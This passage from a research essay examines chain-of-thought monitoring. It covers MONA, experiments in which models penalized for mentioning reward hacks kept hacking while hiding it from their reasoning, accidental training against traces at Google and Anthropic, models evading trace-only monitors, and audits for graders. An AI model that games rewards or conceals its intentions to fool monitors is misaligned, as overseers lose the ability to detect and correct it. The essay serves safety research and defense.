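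Byrnes expects a model trained this way to write increasingly elaborate explanations for its proposals, which could become manipulative or false wherever overseers can't check them. Karnofsky thinks that a habit of making proposals look better than they are is unlikely to lead to a catastrophic loss of control, and Byrnes tends to agree. They disagree more about what remains unsolved. Byrnes argues that a model needs expectations about the future to predict an overseer's verdict, and could develop preferences about the future in the process. Training would not remove those preferences as long as they helped the model win approval. He also expects the method to make advanced AI much less capable, since it prevents the AI from learning which of its proposals worked.

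MONA thus depends less on reasoning traces and more on the overseer. It can work even if the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its proposal, so experiments with swapped traces are weak evidence against it. Consistent errors by the grader are a more serious problem, especially if the model has learned to predict the grader's preferences.

### Penalizing what a model writes

A developer who finds signs of cheating in a trace may want to penalize them. Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 30% of the time and a shortcut always earns the full reward of 1. The developer subtracts 0.8 whenever a trace mentions the shortcut. The average rewards are then

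$$\text{honest: } 0.3 \qquad \text{open shortcut: } 1 - 0.8 = 0.2 \qquad \text{silent shortcut: } 1$$

The penalty may seem to work at first, because honest attempts now get more reward than attempts that openly take the shortcut. But if the model ever takes the shortcut without mentioning it, that attempt gets the most reward, and training makes such attempts more common.

In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this problem in programming tasks. They used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by a stronger reasoning model. GPT-4o caught much more of it when it could read the model's reasoning traces than when it saw only the actions and outputs. But when they trained a model against such a monitor for long enough, the model learned to keep cheating while leaving its intentions out of the trace.

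Google found a similar pattern by accident. In a small training run, the grader that penalized shortcuts could also see the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. After Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

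The 61% figure measures how often certain words appeared, not how many hacks the model disclosed. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and disclosed hacks falling only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that relied only on disclosure could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end. The run was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

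Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake in production models. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models, one of which had already had a separate, much smaller exposure. Redwood Research suspects that these accidents were not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Claude sometimes reasons in its final output, which training does grade, and what it learns there may affect its private reasoning. Redwood Research also warns that later models could show the same tendency if developers train them on traces from these models.

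Experiments in simple settings support the idea that the effects of training on outputs can spread to reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that a model penalized for mentioning a form of cheating in its output also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, even though no penalty applied there. Hiding the reasoning trace from the grader is therefore a sensible but incomplete precaution.

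This creates a problem for process supervision, because grading the steps also affects how the model writes them. If a grader can reliably check that each step follows from the last, the model can earn a high grade only by writing valid steps. If the grader instead rewards reasoning that sounds honest, the model can learn to sound honest. In both cases the trace becomes weaker evidence about whatever the grader rewards, since the model now has a reason to write it that way. Some developers avoid the problem by not grading the steps. Puduppully and colleagues note that the published training methods for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 base their rewards mainly on final answers.

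### The case for reading traces anyway

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups argued that developers should monitor reasoning traces while they still can. They give two reasons traces may reveal misbehavior. A model may need to write out its reasoning to complete a difficult task, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. Training can easily remove the tendency, as in the accidental Google run, but the need is harder to remove because a model that stops writing out its reasoning will start failing at difficult tasks.

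Transformers need written reasoning for long sequential tasks because they have a limited number of layers. Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah (2026) formalize this limit as "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest chain of computation a model can complete without passing through readable text. If a new design runs a 30-layer model's layers four times before writing each token, the longest unreadable chain grows from 30 layers to 120. A task that takes 300 sequential layers could then need only two written tokens instead of nine. Developers can use opaque serial depth to estimate how much a design change could reduce the need for written reasoning, even before they train the model, but it can't guarantee that the tokens will be understandable.

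METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, repeated a Google DeepMind experiment to test whether Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o could hide reasoning that they needed. One model received instructions for disguising its reasoning, a monitor tried to catch it, and another model used the transcripts to improve the instructions over several rounds. On hard tasks that required written reasoning, the models could not hide that reasoning without losing accuracy.

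These models are now old, and newer ones have more control over what they write. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 60.9% of traces of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told about a monitor, Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning while misbehaving and evaded monitors that saw only the trace. But when it had to work on an extra mathematics problem without revealing it, a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. Cheng argues that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has even stronger control over its reasoning, and that this went unnoticed because the relevant test did not exist when Google released the model.

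These results support the argument from need, but the argument covers only the reasoning a task requires. A model sabotaging a program might need to write out how the code works without needing to state its intent to break the code. The trace would then be essential to the task and still show no sign of that intent.

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) objects more broadly to treating traces as a view into a model's thinking. It argues that the human style of a trace, with phrases such as "aha" and "wait a minute", creates false confidence in both the answer and the explanation. This criticism doesn't extend to tool calls, whose effects outside the model fix their meaning. A monitor can therefore check a model's actions without relying on the trace to explain them.

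Both positions can be right, because a trace that doesn't reflect the computation behind an answer can't explain that answer but can still be useful as an alarm. For that, it only has to mention misbehavior more often when misbehavior occurs. For example, a trace full of invalid arithmetic could still contain a plan to cheat on a test. A trace that mentions no misbehavior is much weaker evidence of safety than a stated plan is of misbehavior, particularly if training has penalized the model for writing anything suspicious.

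The value of an alarm can change with each new model, so Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure and report how well monitoring works. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper. A European code of practice calls for AI developers to report this information to the European Union's AI Office.

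### Checks a developer could run

Developers should measure trace validity separately from answer accuracy. Programs can check every step in artificial tasks, and people can check a sample in ordinary ones. The most useful figure is the share of right answers with invalid traces, because a right answer gives reviewers little reason to look closely. If people check 300 randomly chosen traces with right answers and find no invalid ones, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Developers should also run a smaller number of tests in which they change one written step and check whether the answer changes. This shows whether the model is using the step, which a validity check can't show.

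A control trained on corrupted steps can show how much of a gain depends on their content. The developer trains one model on the real steps, one on corrupted steps and one on answers alone, with the same problems and enough training for each to stop improving. The share of the gain that survives corruption is

$$\frac{A_{\text{corrupted}} - A_{\text{answers}}}{A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{answers}}}$$

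where each $A$ is a model's accuracy. On school mathematics problems with 15 operations, scrambling the first 30% of the sentences left about 68% of the gain, and swapping the traces left none. In the small students trained on Wilson mazes, swapping left all of it. The ratio means little if the real steps barely improve on answers alone, as happened when Qwen3-8B trained on the same mazes. When the steps are graded instead of imitated, the equivalent control uses random grades. Repeating these training runs on a frontier model would be expensive, so developers will probably have to use smaller models from several families and treat the results as a guide.

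Both measurements should include problems harder than those in training, because validity can hold up on familiar problems and then fall quickly on harder ones. Changing the question is another useful test, and it exposed unneeded steps in the solutions that Puduppully and colleagues checked. The effect was larger in problems with more irrelevant facts, where the share of correct solutions with unneeded steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%.

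Developers also need to know exactly what the grader sees. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of its input. If 8% of all inputs expose the reasoning, the chance of finding at least one in the sample is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or more than 99.9%. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%. To detect rare errors, a program can alter only the reasoning in many episodes and check whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that building a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would take a couple of person-weeks.

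An audit of the grader should count mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections separately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are flawed. A grader that approves 50 of the flawed steps and every sound one is 95% accurate, and so is a grader that rejects all the flawed steps and 50 sound ones. In reinforcement learning, mistaken approvals usually do more harm, so developers should repeat the audit during training and look most closely at approved steps that are becoming more common.
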